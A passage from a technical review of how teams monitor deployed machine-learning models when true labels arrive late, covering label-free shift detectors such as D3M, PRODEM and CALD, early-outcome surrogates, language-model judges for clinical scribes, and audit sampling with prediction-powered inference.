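|---|---|---|
| Shifts counted as harmful | 2,971 | 1,218 |
| Harmful shifts detected | 83% | 67% |
| Alarms that were false | 11% | 41% |

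The gap in false alarms overstates the difference between the two tests, because when fewer shifts count as harmful, a larger share of alarms will be false even if the test is equally reliable. If these averages applied to all the shifts pooled together, the two tests would have raised false alarms on about 7% and 9% of the harmless shifts.

Census data provided more natural shifts. The researchers trained a model for each US state on 2014 data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years. The sensitive test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and only 2% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error detected just 1%. Even a small rise in error counted as harmful, so many of the missed shifts may not have mattered much.

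The strict test has the stronger guarantee and raised fewer false alarms, but it missed many more shifts, including every one in the house-price data. Most of the published results therefore come from the test with the weaker guarantee.

The assumption behind both tests held in only about half of the simulated and natural shifts. Where it failed, the wrongly flagged share was often less than one percentage point above its reference level. An excess that small usually won't cause a false alarm in the strict test, because that test leaves out all the unflagged large errors (6% of claims in the insurer's case). The sensitive test lacks this margin, so with zero tolerance and enough data, an excess of one point would eventually cause a false alarm. A tolerance of a point or two would prevent this, but nobody can measure the excess during a blind period.

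### Predicting the errors of a fraud model

In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, Sethi, Gupta and three colleagues at Mastercard (2025) apply error prediction to payment fraud, where labels take one to six months to arrive. Their system, PRODEM, trains a "meta-model" to reproduce the fraud model's score and to predict the probability that the fraud model is wrong. The fraud model has to be fast and easy to explain, but the meta-model doesn't, so it can be larger and may find patterns that the fraud model misses.

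PRODEM uses the predicted errors to fill in a confusion matrix. If the fraud model flags a transaction and the meta-model predicts an error, PRODEM counts the transaction as a false positive. It raises an alarm if the estimated number of false positives, or their ratio to true positives, rises more than 25% above its baseline. It also raises an alarm if the estimated share of fraud caught, measured by value, falls more than 25% below its baseline.

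The researchers used nine months of data on card transactions and on card accounts. They trained the fraud model on the first two months and the meta-model on the third, then monitored the next six. In the table, the "best alternative" is the best result from the other label-free methods they tried.

| | Transactions | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per month | Over 3 million | About 5 million |
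| Fraud rate | 0.42% of approved transactions | 0.91% |
| Predicted errors that were real (best alternative) | 66% (51%) | 68% (45%) |
| Real errors that were predicted (best alternative) | 64% (48%) | 65% (49%) |
| Month of first alarm (best alternative) | 4 (5) | 4 (5) |
| Change in false positives, months 1 to 6 | +201%, estimated at +170% | +173%, estimated at +144% |
| Change in share of fraud value caught, months 1 to 6 | −56%, estimated at −34% | −32%, estimated at −51% |

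PRODEM tracked the rise in false positives fairly well. Its estimates of the fraud caught were much worse, too high on one dataset and too low on the other. The published formula for that measure also divides by the total value of actual fraud, which a bank can't know until the labels arrive.

The one-month lead is weak evidence. It depends on the alarm thresholds that Sethi and colleagues set for the alternatives, and lower thresholds might have produced earlier alarms. Both fraud models got worse, so the experiment can't show how often PRODEM would raise an alarm about a healthy model. PRODEM doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms, and the data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

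A bank might also be unable to get an alarm by month 4, when it came in the experiment. The meta-model learns from the labels for the third month of data, which can take up to six months to arrive. A bank that waited for all of them couldn't finish training the meta-model until month 6 of monitoring. An alarm in month 4 would be realistic only if the labels arrived within four months or the bank trained on an incomplete set.

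### Why models disagree about unfamiliar cases

Other methods check whether several models that do equally well on the reference data still agree on new cases, rather than predicting errors.

Suppose the lender has thousands of past loans of up to $20,000. Any good model must give roughly the right default rates for those loans, so good models largely agree about them. Now applicants start asking for $50,000. One model may predict that risk keeps rising with loan size, while another predicts that it levels off. The old loans are consistent with both predictions, but the models disagree about the $50,000 loans, so at least one must be wrong.

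Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced a test called Detectron in 2022. For each production window, Detectron trains new classifiers to stay accurate on the training data while disagreeing with the deployed model on as many of the new cases as possible. It raises an alarm if they disagree with the model more often than similar classifiers do on reference cases not used in training. The test requires access to the training data and new training for every window.

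The deployed model may be right even when the second model disagrees with it. Amoukou and colleagues give the example of a perfect classifier whose inputs move into a new region. The classifier is still correct in that region, but a second classifier that matches it on the old data can easily differ from it there, which causes a false alarm.

They also compared Detectron with their own sensitive test on the health data. With 8,593 production cases, Detectron detected 98% of the harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their own test detected 74% of the harmful shifts, and 4% of its alarms were false. However, Detectron also raised alarms in 88% of runs with 1,000 cases and no shift. A calibrated test should rarely do that, so Detectron was probably miscalibrated in this setup, and the comparison may be unfair to it.

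### D3M in three stages

Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M to measure disagreement without retraining anything or keeping the training data:

1. **Training.** Train a neural network whose last layer is Bayesian, so that it gives a distribution of possible scores for each case. The average over this distribution is the deployed model's prediction.
2. **Calibration.** Draw $m$ held-out reference cases, without their labels. Sample 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for them from the network's distribution, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed model. Repeat this 1,000 times to learn how high the maximum normally gets.
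3. **Deployment.** Compute the same maximum for $m$ production cases, and raise an alarm if it is at or above the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the 1,000 reference values.

With $\bar y_i$ as the deployed model's prediction for case $i$ and $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ as the prediction in sampled set $k$, the statistic is

$$\phi = \max_k \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{(k)} \ne \bar y_i\big]$$

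Suppose a hospital checks 50 patients at a time with $\alpha$ set to 10%, and the maximum disagreement was below 24%, or 12 patients, in 90% of the reference draws. If some sampled set disagrees with the deployed model about 15 of the latest 50 patients, D3M raises an alarm.

D3M resembles confidence-based estimation. It draws each alternative prediction at random from the sampled probabilities, so with the settings used in every experiment except the pathology one, the average disagreement rate equals one minus the model's average confidence. D3M uses the highest of 5,000 such rates, so its result also reflects random variation, but an overconfident model would appear accurate under both methods.

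Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. They trained one model on data from heart patients in Cleveland and Hungary and applied it to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. They trained a second on CIFAR-10 images and applied it to CIFAR-10.1, a later collection made in almost the same way. They trained a third to detect cancer in lymph-node slides and applied it to slides from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. The table gives the share of production windows in which each method raised an alarm, with $\alpha$ at 10%.

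| Data and method | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Heart disease, Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% | not given | not given |
| Images, D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Images, Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% | not given | not given |
| Pathology, D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Pathology, Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% | not given | not given |

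D3M needs about 100 cases to be reliable on the first two datasets. With 50 heart patients, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across training runs.

The researchers repeated the training with new random seeds until ten runs had false positive rates below 10% on unshifted data, and they reported only those ten. A hospital could apply the same check before deployment, so this is a reasonable way to use D3M, but the results don't show how often a first attempt would pass.

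These three datasets also can't show whether D3M ignores harmless shifts, because every shift in them was harmful. An ordinary drift test can do well under those conditions. One such test, a classifier trained to tell old cases from new, detected the heart-disease shift in 98% of windows of 50 patients, more often than D3M or Detectron.

The hospital data are more informative. They cover more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the model predicts death within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed over the half-years after training, and D3M raised few alarms. In another test, the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients over 85. Performance fell, and the alarm rates of D3M and the other methods rose. The paper plots these false and true positive rates without giving the numbers.

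### What the proofs about D3M establish

The theorems apply to an idealised D3M that searches every model with a low enough error on the reference data. Given enough training data, its false-alarm rate under harmless shifts is at most about $\alpha$. But a shift counts as harmless only if none of those models disagrees with the deployed model more often than it did before the shift. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover Amoukou and colleagues' perfect classifier, although its accuracy never changed.

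A lemma in the paper is meant to connect disagreement with lost accuracy. It requires disagreement to rise by at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs and $\epsilon$ is an error rate on the reference data. But this rise is the change in the probability that two particular models disagree, so it can't exceed $\kappa$. The lemma's condition therefore fails once the inputs have changed, so the lemma doesn't show that extra disagreement implies lost accuracy.

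The converse is sounder. If $P(Y\mid X)$ hasn't changed and the models searched include the true relation, a loss of accuracy means that the true model disagrees with the deployed model more than before. Even then, D3M detects the loss only if the *highest* disagreement among the models searched also rises. It may not rise if the deployed model was poor to begin with, because other models may already have disagreed with it just as much on the reference data. A further theorem shows that when the highest disagreement doesn't rise, the detection rate is no better than roughly the false alarm rate, however many cases arrive.

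*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts disagreement-based detection to models such as TabPFN, which read a table of labelled examples and make predictions without training on the task. The detector, CALD, briefly adjusts the model's final layers to contradict its own predictions on a window of production data while staying correct on a few labelled reference cases. Doing both is harder when the window resembles familiar data, so CALD raises an alarm when the error on the reference cases is unusually *low*. On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful shifts and had the best trade-off on harmless ones.

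CALD's guarantees are modest. With $K$ calibration rounds, the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha + 1/(K+1)$, but only when the input distribution hasn't changed. For $\alpha$ at 5% and 99 rounds, this limit is 6%. A theorem also guarantees a detectable signal when the shift is severe enough, but none of the ten datasets the researchers checked met its condition.

### Copying the model, and testing it in reverse

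*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) trains a "student" model to copy the deployed model's predictions on the training inputs. It then feeds each disagreement between the two models' predictions into the Page-Hinkley test as though it were an error. In tests on 19 data streams, each alarm triggered retraining on the latest 500 or 1,000 labelled cases. Compared with never retraining, STUDD improved predictions on eight streams, made no difference on nine and made them worse on two. On a stream of insect recordings with sudden changes, it matched a detector given every label. On a bicycle-hire stream, it raised no alarm and did no better than a model that was never retrained, while the detector with labels did far better. STUDD didn't help on a credit-scoring stream either. It used fewer labels for retraining than the other label-free detectors, but its predictive performance ranked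 below theirs on average.

In reverse testing, the team labels production cases with the deployed model's predictions, trains a new model on them, and scores that model on the labelled reference data. A poor score suggests that the predictions no longer follow the old relation between inputs and outcomes, but it can also result from a change in the mix of cases. If only self-employed people applied for loans this month, the new model would learn nothing about salaried workers and would do badly on the old loans, even if every prediction this month was right. To allow for this, the lender could run the same procedure on a reference sample with a similar mix of applicants and compare the scores.

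### Three hard cases

The table shows which published guarantees still hold in the situations where a second model is most likely to be wrong. PRODEM and STUDD have no published guarantees.

| Guarantee | Concept drift with unchanged inputs | A blind spot shared by all the models | An outdated error predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoukou and colleagues' limit on false alarms | Survives | Survives while wrong flags don't become more common | Fails if wrong flags become more common |
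| Idealised D3M's limit on false alarms | Survives | Survives, because the shift counts as harmless | Has no error predictor |
| Idealised D3M's promise to detect harm | Fails | Fails | Has no error predictor |
| CALD's limit on false alarms | Survives | Applies only if the inputs haven't changed | Has no error predictor |

No method in this section can detect concept drift when the inputs stay the same, and neither can any other monitor without labels. Suppose a court ruling raises the compensation for whiplash, and the share of the insurer's claims with large errors doubles from 20% to 40%. The claims look the same as before, so the monitor still flags 16% of them. The limits on false alarms still hold, but only because the monitor does not respond to the change.

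Disagreement between models doesn't reveal errors when they all extrapolate in the same wrong way. This is a particular risk for D3M, whose sampled models differ only in the last layer and rely on the same features. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, with an average confidence of 90%. Then a new kind of case replaces a tenth of the old ones, and the model gets all the new cases wrong with 99% confidence. Its accuracy falls to 81%, but its average confidence rises to 90.9%, so the average disagreement between the sampled models and the deployed one falls. An error predictor can miss the same cases, because the reference data contain no examples of the model failing on them.

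An error predictor goes out of date when the first model starts to fail on different kinds of cases. Suppose the insurer's monitor mostly flags claims that involve lawyers, because their costs used to be hard to predict. A new law then narrows the range of payouts, and the cost model becomes accurate on nearly all of these claims. Lawyers also take on more cases, which raises the share of flagged claims from 16% to 30%. The monitor's lower bound on the share of claims with large errors is now 28%. If the other claims are as hard to predict as before and a tenth of the flagged ones still have large errors, the true share has fallen to 8%. The assumption behind the guarantee has failed, and a false alarm is almost certain once enough claims have arrived.

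Retraining the first model has a similar effect, because it changes which cases the model gets wrong. The insurer would then need a new error predictor and new thresholds, and both require labelled claims. It can check an existing error predictor by counting wrong flags among newly settled claims, but the oldest of those claims date from two years ago. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* makes the general point that the assumptions behind label-free guarantees are hard to validate.

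## Can early outcomes, human review or a small audited sample replace late labels?

Label-free methods miss concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, but teams can often get some information about recent outcomes within weeks. Borrowers miss payments before they default, bank customers dispute card payments they don't recognise, and a hospital can ask a radiologist to reread some of this month's X-rays.

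### When early arrears can stand in for default

Suppose that 10% of borrowers in the lender's reference data fell 30 days behind on a payment within their first three months. Of these, 32% went on to default, compared with 2% of the others, so the 12-month default rate was

$$0.10 \times 32\% + 0.90 \times 2\% = 5\%$$

Suppose layoffs now raise the share of loans in early arrears from 10% to 20%. If loans in early arrears still default at 32% and the rest at 2%, the overall default rate will be 8%. Among one month's 200 loans, that increase in arrears is 4.7 standard errors, so the lender would have strong evidence by the end of month 4. If it relied on fully matured loans, it would have to wait until month 14.

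This calculation is a simple surrogate index, a forecast of the long-run outcome $Y$ from early outcomes $S$ and inputs $X$, based on older cases. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) writes it as

$$\mu(S,X) = E[Y \mid S, X]$$

Researchers developed the index for experiments whose long-run results they couldn't wait for. It relies on two conditions in addition to a sound experiment. Prentice's condition, from 1989, is that once we know someone's early outcomes and inputs, knowing which treatment $A$ they received tells us nothing more about the long-run outcome:

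$$Y \perp A \mid S, X$$

Comparability requires the relationship between early and late outcomes to be the same in the old and new data.

For a monitor, the "treatment" is the passage of time, and the two conditions become one. Borrowers with the same application and the same early arrears must default at the same rate now as in the reference data. This is weaker than requiring a constant $P(Y\mid X)$. Layoffs, for example, can change $P(Y\mid X)$ by any amount, as long as the whole change shows up in early arrears.

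Arrears can fall without defaults falling if borrowers differ in ways the lender doesn't observe. Suppose some borrowers fall into arrears because they forget to pay and others because they are short of money. The lender starts sending payment reminders, and arrears fall from 10% to 6% because the forgetful borrowers now pay on time. The index falls to 3.8%, but defaults stay at 5% because those borrowers would have paid eventually. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that unobserved causes shared by the early and late outcomes lead to this kind of overestimate. An intervention can even improve the early outcome while worsening the late one, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

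### A payment holiday breaks the link

Now suppose the lender responds to the layoffs with a payment holiday that lets anyone who loses their job skip the first three payments. A skipped payment doesn't count as late, so early arrears fall to 4%. The holiday postpones payments but doesn't restore anyone's income, so 8% of borrowers still default.

| | In early arrears | Default rate if in arrears | Default rate if not | Surrogate index | True default rate |
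|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 10% | 32% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Layoffs | 20% | 32% | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Layoffs and payment holiday | 4% | 32% | 7% | 3.2% | 8% |

The index falls by a third while the true default rate rises by more than half. The lender could add "took a payment holiday" to the index, but nobody in the reference data took one, so the lender would have no default rate for that group until the new loans matured.

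Other early outcomes can also mislead. Disputes depend on customers noticing a payment and reporting it, so a new dispute button in a bank's app could increase disputes even if fraud hasn't risen. Staff may override a model less often because it has improved or because they have stopped checking it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. Complaints miss some kinds of error, since few people complain about getting a loan that they later fail to repay.

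### How well surrogates have worked

The best evidence for surrogates comes from online experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used 14 days of data from Netflix experiments to predict effects at day 63. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the measured effects about 95% of the time. Agreement is easy if most changes have no clear effect, however, and the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that had a significant benefit at day 63.

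Zhang and colleagues' index used early readings of the long-term outcome itself. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, calls the simplest version an "autosurrogate", which may be only a short-run effect multiplied by a conversion factor. A lender could similarly multiply three-month defaults by four. Combining several early signals can work better. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, effects estimated with a surrogate index became indistinguishable from effects on actual 18-month revenue. A targeting policy based directly on revenue from the first one to six months didn't detectably beat the existing policy.

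Surrogates are probably less reliable for monitoring than in these experiments. An experiment compares two groups over the same period, so a recession or payment holiday affects both groups and much of the error cancels out. A monitor compares this year with an earlier one and has no control group.

Once labels mature, a team can check whether the old relationships held. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, propose such an audit. They treat even a recorded default as a proxy, because it is an imperfect measure of creditworthiness. They trained models on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013, tested them on 293,057 from 2016, and fixed their thresholds before interpreting the results. The audit has five parts:

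1. Check whether the old model still ranks borrowers as well as before, using AUC.
2. Train a new model on 2016 loans and measure how much better it ranks held-out 2016 loans than the old model does. This difference is the "oracle gap".
3. Measure calibration, then shift all the probabilities to match the 2016 default rate and measure it again.
4. Check whether each input's association with default has changed.
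5. Alter some of the 2016 labels by a known rule and check whether the oracle gap grows.

Ranking was stable, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.66 in both years, and the oracle gap averaged only 0.013. But the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predicted probabilities were off by 7 to 8 points on average. Shifting the probabilities reduced the average error to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. Shoeibi and colleagues can't say why the default rate rose. The dataset keeps only resolved loans, so labels that mature unevenly could explain part of the rise.

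A clean result proves little. When 1.5%, 4.6% or 9.2% of labels were altered, the oracle gap responded clearly only at 9.2%, and only for random forests. Gradient boosting fell just short of the threshold, and logistic regression didn't reach it either. The lender's rise from 5% to 8% would change about 3% of labels, less than the 4.6% alteration that the oracle gap failed to reveal. The calibration check could still detect a higher overall rate.

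### Language models as judges

For models that write text, there may be no outcome to wait for. An AI scribe, for example, drafts notes of medical consultations, and the label is a clinician's verdict on whether a note is correct, complete and safe. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week, far more than clinicians can review. Teams therefore use another language model, called a judge, to grade each note against written criteria.

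Judges have particular trouble with omissions, such as a missing instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of eight judge designs in which judges were little better than chance at telling complete notes from notes with a fact removed. In a paediatric evaluation, judges limited to pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

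A judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss every unsafe one. Suppose it passes five unsafe notes and fails five safe ones out of 100, so it agrees with clinicians on 90. It has caught 90% of the unsafe notes if there were 50 of them, but none if there were only five.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) collected several verdicts from the same judge on each case and found that the errors were highly correlated. For judges from the MiniMax family, the correlation on one dataset was about 0.7. At that level, a majority vote of five verdicts from a judge that is 80% accurate would be right about 81% of the time, compared with 94% if the errors were independent.

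### Has the system changed, or the judge?

If a judge starts to pass fewer notes, the scribe may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. A vendor can update the judge's underlying model without changing the product's name, and small changes to the judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. In one audit of three commercial scribes, a new instruction alone raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

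A newer judge model isn't reliably better than the one it replaces. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions of two model families. Only two showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests, and both were moves from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. The newest MiniMax judge still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

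Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses fixed reference cases to tell the two explanations apart:

1. Before monitoring starts, set aside cases that people have scored, and record the judge's average difference from the human scores.
2. At regular intervals, have the current judge rescore one of these cases.
3. Run a sequential test on the difference. Nothing the monitored system does can affect these old cases, so an alarm points to the judge.
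4. Run another sequential test on the judge's scores for new cases.
5. If the reference cases trigger an alarm before the new cases do, or within a set number of cases afterwards, blame the judge. If only the new cases trigger an alarm, or the reference cases do so too late, blame the system.

In simulated streams of chatbot answers, Li gave the judge a stricter prompt and had it rescore one of 200 reference cases after every five new ones. The rule wrongly attributed the change in scores to the system in 29 of 120 runs when the wait for the second alarm was 50 cases, and in 10 when it was 300. On a dataset of summaries, where the stricter prompt had a larger effect, the longer wait reduced these errors from five to none. The method is unreliable with too few reference checks. In a test with an artificial drop in scores, using 50 reference cases and one check per 20 new answers, it wrongly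 attributed the drop to the system in 98 of 120 runs.

Li also tried the usual practice of repeating an ordinary significance test on a rolling window. The repeated test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing changed, compared with 3% for the sequential test.

In half of the 120 runs, the system had also got worse, and the rule is designed to attribute the problem to the judge when that happens. A team that gets this result still has to check recent cases with a trusted judge or human reviewers.

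Reference cases also age. A judge can keep scoring old notes correctly while it fails on a new kind of patient or a new kind of error. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of fresh cases. These pass rates illustrate how the two checks work together:

| What happened | Judge, new notes | Judge, fixed notes | Clinicians, new notes |
|---|---|---|---|
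| Before any change | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The judge became stricter | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| The scribe got worse in a way the judge detects | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| The scribe began to omit instructions that the judge doesn't check | 90% | 90% | 80% |

Only fresh human review reveals the last problem. The team can also cause it by keeping whichever version of the scribe's prompt scores highest, because this favours errors that the judge overlooks. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a prompt that reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points when scored by one judge, but by 13.1 when scored by a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. They want independent clinical tests of any change based on a judge's scores, though they say the feasibility and benefits of their proposals still need testing.

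### How many cases to audit

A random audit gives an unbiased estimate of current accuracy, provided that the reviewers are right. If accuracy is 90% and reviewers check 400 random cases, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{400}} = 0.015$$

or 1.5 points. With 100 cases it is 3 points. The last column below gives the drop from 90% that a one-sided 5% test would detect four times out of five.

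| Cases audited | Standard error | 95% interval | Detectable drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | ±5.9 points | 8.2 points |
| 400 | 1.5 points | ±2.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,600 | 0.75 points | ±1.5 points | 1.9 points |

Halving the detectable drop takes four times as many cases. The table assumes a single test and an exactly known starting accuracy. If the 90% came from an earlier audit of 400 cases, the standard error of the change would be 2.1 points instead of 1.5.

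Rare outcomes are harder to audit. If 1% of card payments are fraudulent, a random sample of 400 contains about four frauds, too few to estimate recall. Finding 100 frauds would require a sample of about 10,000 payments.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudge 5% of a model's correct outputs and 5% of its wrong ones, a model that is 90% accurate appears to be 86% accurate. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. They recommend that reviewers give their own verdict before seeing the AI judge's.

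An audit can replace a late label only when somebody can determine the correct label now. A radiologist can often do this for an X-ray, and a clinician can check a note against the recording of the consultation. But a loan officer who rereads an application can only predict again whether the applicant will default. A lender that approves some applicants at random to obtain missing labels still has to wait for those loans to mature.

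### Correcting a proxy with an audit

A team doesn't have to choose between a large set of doubtful scores and a small set of good ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two:

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i)}_{\text{proxy on unaudited cases}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - f(x_j)\big)}_{\text{correction from audited cases}}$$

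Suppose a judge passes 92% of 10,000 notes. Clinicians audit another 400, chosen at random. The judge passes 372 of these (93%), but the clinicians pass only 344 (86%), so the correction is −7 points. The estimate is

$$92\% - 7\% = 85\%$$

The audit alone would give an estimate of 86%. The combined estimate is one percentage point lower because the judge's scores suggest that the audited notes happened to be slightly better than the rest.

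The correction removes the judge's bias however large it is, but the interval becomes narrower only if the judge's verdicts track the clinicians' closely enough. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-f)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}}$$

All four rows below use the same 400 audited notes and the same pass rates.

| What the estimate uses | Audited notes on which judge and clinicians disagree | 95% interval |
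|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' verdicts only | – | ±3.4 points |
| A fairly good judge and 10,000 other notes | 36 | ±2.9 points |
| A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the clinicians' | 76 | ±4.2 points |
| The fairly good judge, but only 400 other notes | 36 | ±3.9 points |

Without the judge, the clinicians would have to review about 550 notes to get ±2.9 points, so the judge saves them about 150 reviews. With the unrelated judge, or with too few unaudited notes, the team would do better to ignore the judge. When unaudited cases are plentiful, the method narrows the interval only if the correlation between proxy and label exceeds half the ratio of the proxy's standard deviation to the label's, $\sigma_f/(2\sigma_y)$. If the standard deviations are equal, the correlation must be above 0.5.

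*PPI++* (2023) reduces this risk by multiplying the proxy by a weight $\lambda$ in both the average and the correction. A weight of 0 ignores the proxy, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The paper states that its intervals "always improve" on those from labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only with enough labels, because the team has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same small audit. For normally distributed data and $n$ labels, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between the proxy and the label exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.05 with 400 labels, 0.10 with 100 and 0.24 with 20. *No Free Lunch* also finds that using the same labels to choose the weight and compute the interval tends to make the interval too narrow.

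*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* adapts the method for continuous monitoring. It applies a test like Podkopaev and Ramdas's to a few true labels combined with many synthetic ones. The test's limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the quality of the synthetic labels.

Unlike the label-free methods, this approach can detect concept drift when the inputs stay the same, because the audited labels are current. A correction from last quarter couldn't do this, because if the judge now misses more errors, subtracting the old 7 points would leave the estimate too high.

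### Requesting labels after an alarm

Some methods save reviewers' time by requesting labels only when something looks wrong. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) does this in two stages. In one version, the first stage tracks the model's uncertainty, which requires no labels. When it raises an alarm, the second stage requests labels for equal numbers of cases from before and after that point. It trains a classifier on each set, tests it on the other, and confirms the drift only if the errors are unusually high compared with those from randomly shuffled data.

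On seven of eight synthetic datasets, this version requested labels for 13% to 35% of cases. It usually detected drift far more reliably than the label-free methods and often matched or beat DDM, which had every label. Because the method requests labels only after the monitor raises an alarm, they can cancel a false alarm but can't reveal a change that the monitor missed. On the eighth dataset, where only $P(Y\mid X)$ changed, the monitor never raised an alarm, so the method requested no labels and missed every change, while DDM detected them well.

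Pham and colleagues avoid this dependence with CDSeer, a detector that requests labels at a steady rate:

1. Group the latest 1,000 cases into clusters of similar inputs.
2. Ask an expert to label one case from each cluster. The expert may swap it for an easier case from the same cluster.
3. Spread the 15 most recent labels to similar cases nearby, and train an "inspector" model on the result.
4. Compare the inspector's predictions with the deployed model's, and feed the disagreements into the Page-Hinkley test.

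The tests used three datasets in which the inputs stayed the same while $P(Y\mid X)$ changed twice. ECHO, an earlier method, chooses cases by the model's confidence.

| Data | CDSeer: labels, precision, recall | ECHO: labels, precision, recall | Page-Hinkley with all labels: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 0.6%, 71%, 100% | 48%, 14%, 100% | 100%, 50% |
| SEA (synthetic) | 0.6%, 62%, 80% | 100%, 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
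| Sine (synthetic) | 0.6%, 48%, 80% | 0.03%, 100%, 50% | 100%, 50% |

CDSeer detected most of the changes with very few labels, although about half of its alarms on Sine were false. These rates are imprecise because each dataset had only two changes. On records of computing jobs at Google, where nobody knew the true dates of drift, CDSeer detected only 36% of the changes that the Page-Hinkley test had flagged using every label.

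Requested labels can also arrive late. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, study active learning, in which a model requests labels for the cases it expects to learn most from. While it waits, it may request labels for many nearly identical cases. Their method temporarily fills in the missing labels using similar cases, giving more weight to recent labels. After a drift alarm, it also raises the labelling rate to four times the normal rate, then lowers it to half the normal rate. With a normal rate of 10%, it would label 40% of the next 143 cases and 5% of the following 857, for a total of about 100 labels, the same number as at the normal rate.

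This schedule improved accuracy, but it needs a timely alarm. On the dataset Castellani and colleagues report, ADWIN with only the requested labels worked well only if they labelled more than a quarter of cases and the delay was under 200 cases. They therefore switched to a detector that monitors the inputs. That suited most of their experiments, where they created the drift by corrupting inputs, but it would miss a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ alone.

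### The bias of auditing only suspicious cases

Reviewers want to spend their time on cases that look wrong. Suppose a monitor marks 1,000 of 10,000 notes as suspicious, and 40% of the suspicious notes contain errors, compared with 5% of the rest. Overall accuracy is 91.5%, but an audit of only the suspicious notes would estimate it at 60%. If the error rate among the other notes then doubled to 10%, overall accuracy would fall to 87%, but the audit estimate would still be 60%.

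The team can correct this bias by auditing both groups and weighting each result by the group's share of all notes. The choice of how many to audit from each group matters:

| How the team chooses 400 notes | Standard error of overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 390 suspicious, 10 others | 6.2 points |
| 200 suspicious, 200 others | 1.4 points |
| 80 suspicious, 320 others | 1.2 points |
| At random from all notes | 1.4 points |

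With only ten ordinary notes in the audit, one error among them changes the estimate by nine points. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes the same instability in methods that label mainly uncertain cases, and tests mixing in uniform random sampling. In its experiment, the best mix for standard uncertainty sampling typically gave uniform sampling three-quarters of the weight.

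In the example, even a good allocation reduces the standard error by only about 0.2 points compared with a random sample. Li reports a related theoretical result from *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026). With enough data, choosing which cases to label by uncertainty estimates an average no better than labelling at a fixed rate. Targeted review still helps a team find and correct individual errors, and the team can keep those results separate from its random audit.

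## How is performance measured when the model decides which cases get labels?

The lender can't use an audit to find out whether declined applicants would have repaid. Other organisations have selective labels too. A bank's fraud investigators have time to check only the transactions with the highest fraud scores, so for weeks those are almost the only ones with labels. A hospital gets a laboratory result only for patients whose doctor ordered the test. If these decisions follow a model's predictions, the predictions also determine which cases will have labels for evaluating the model.

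### Verification bias in medical tests

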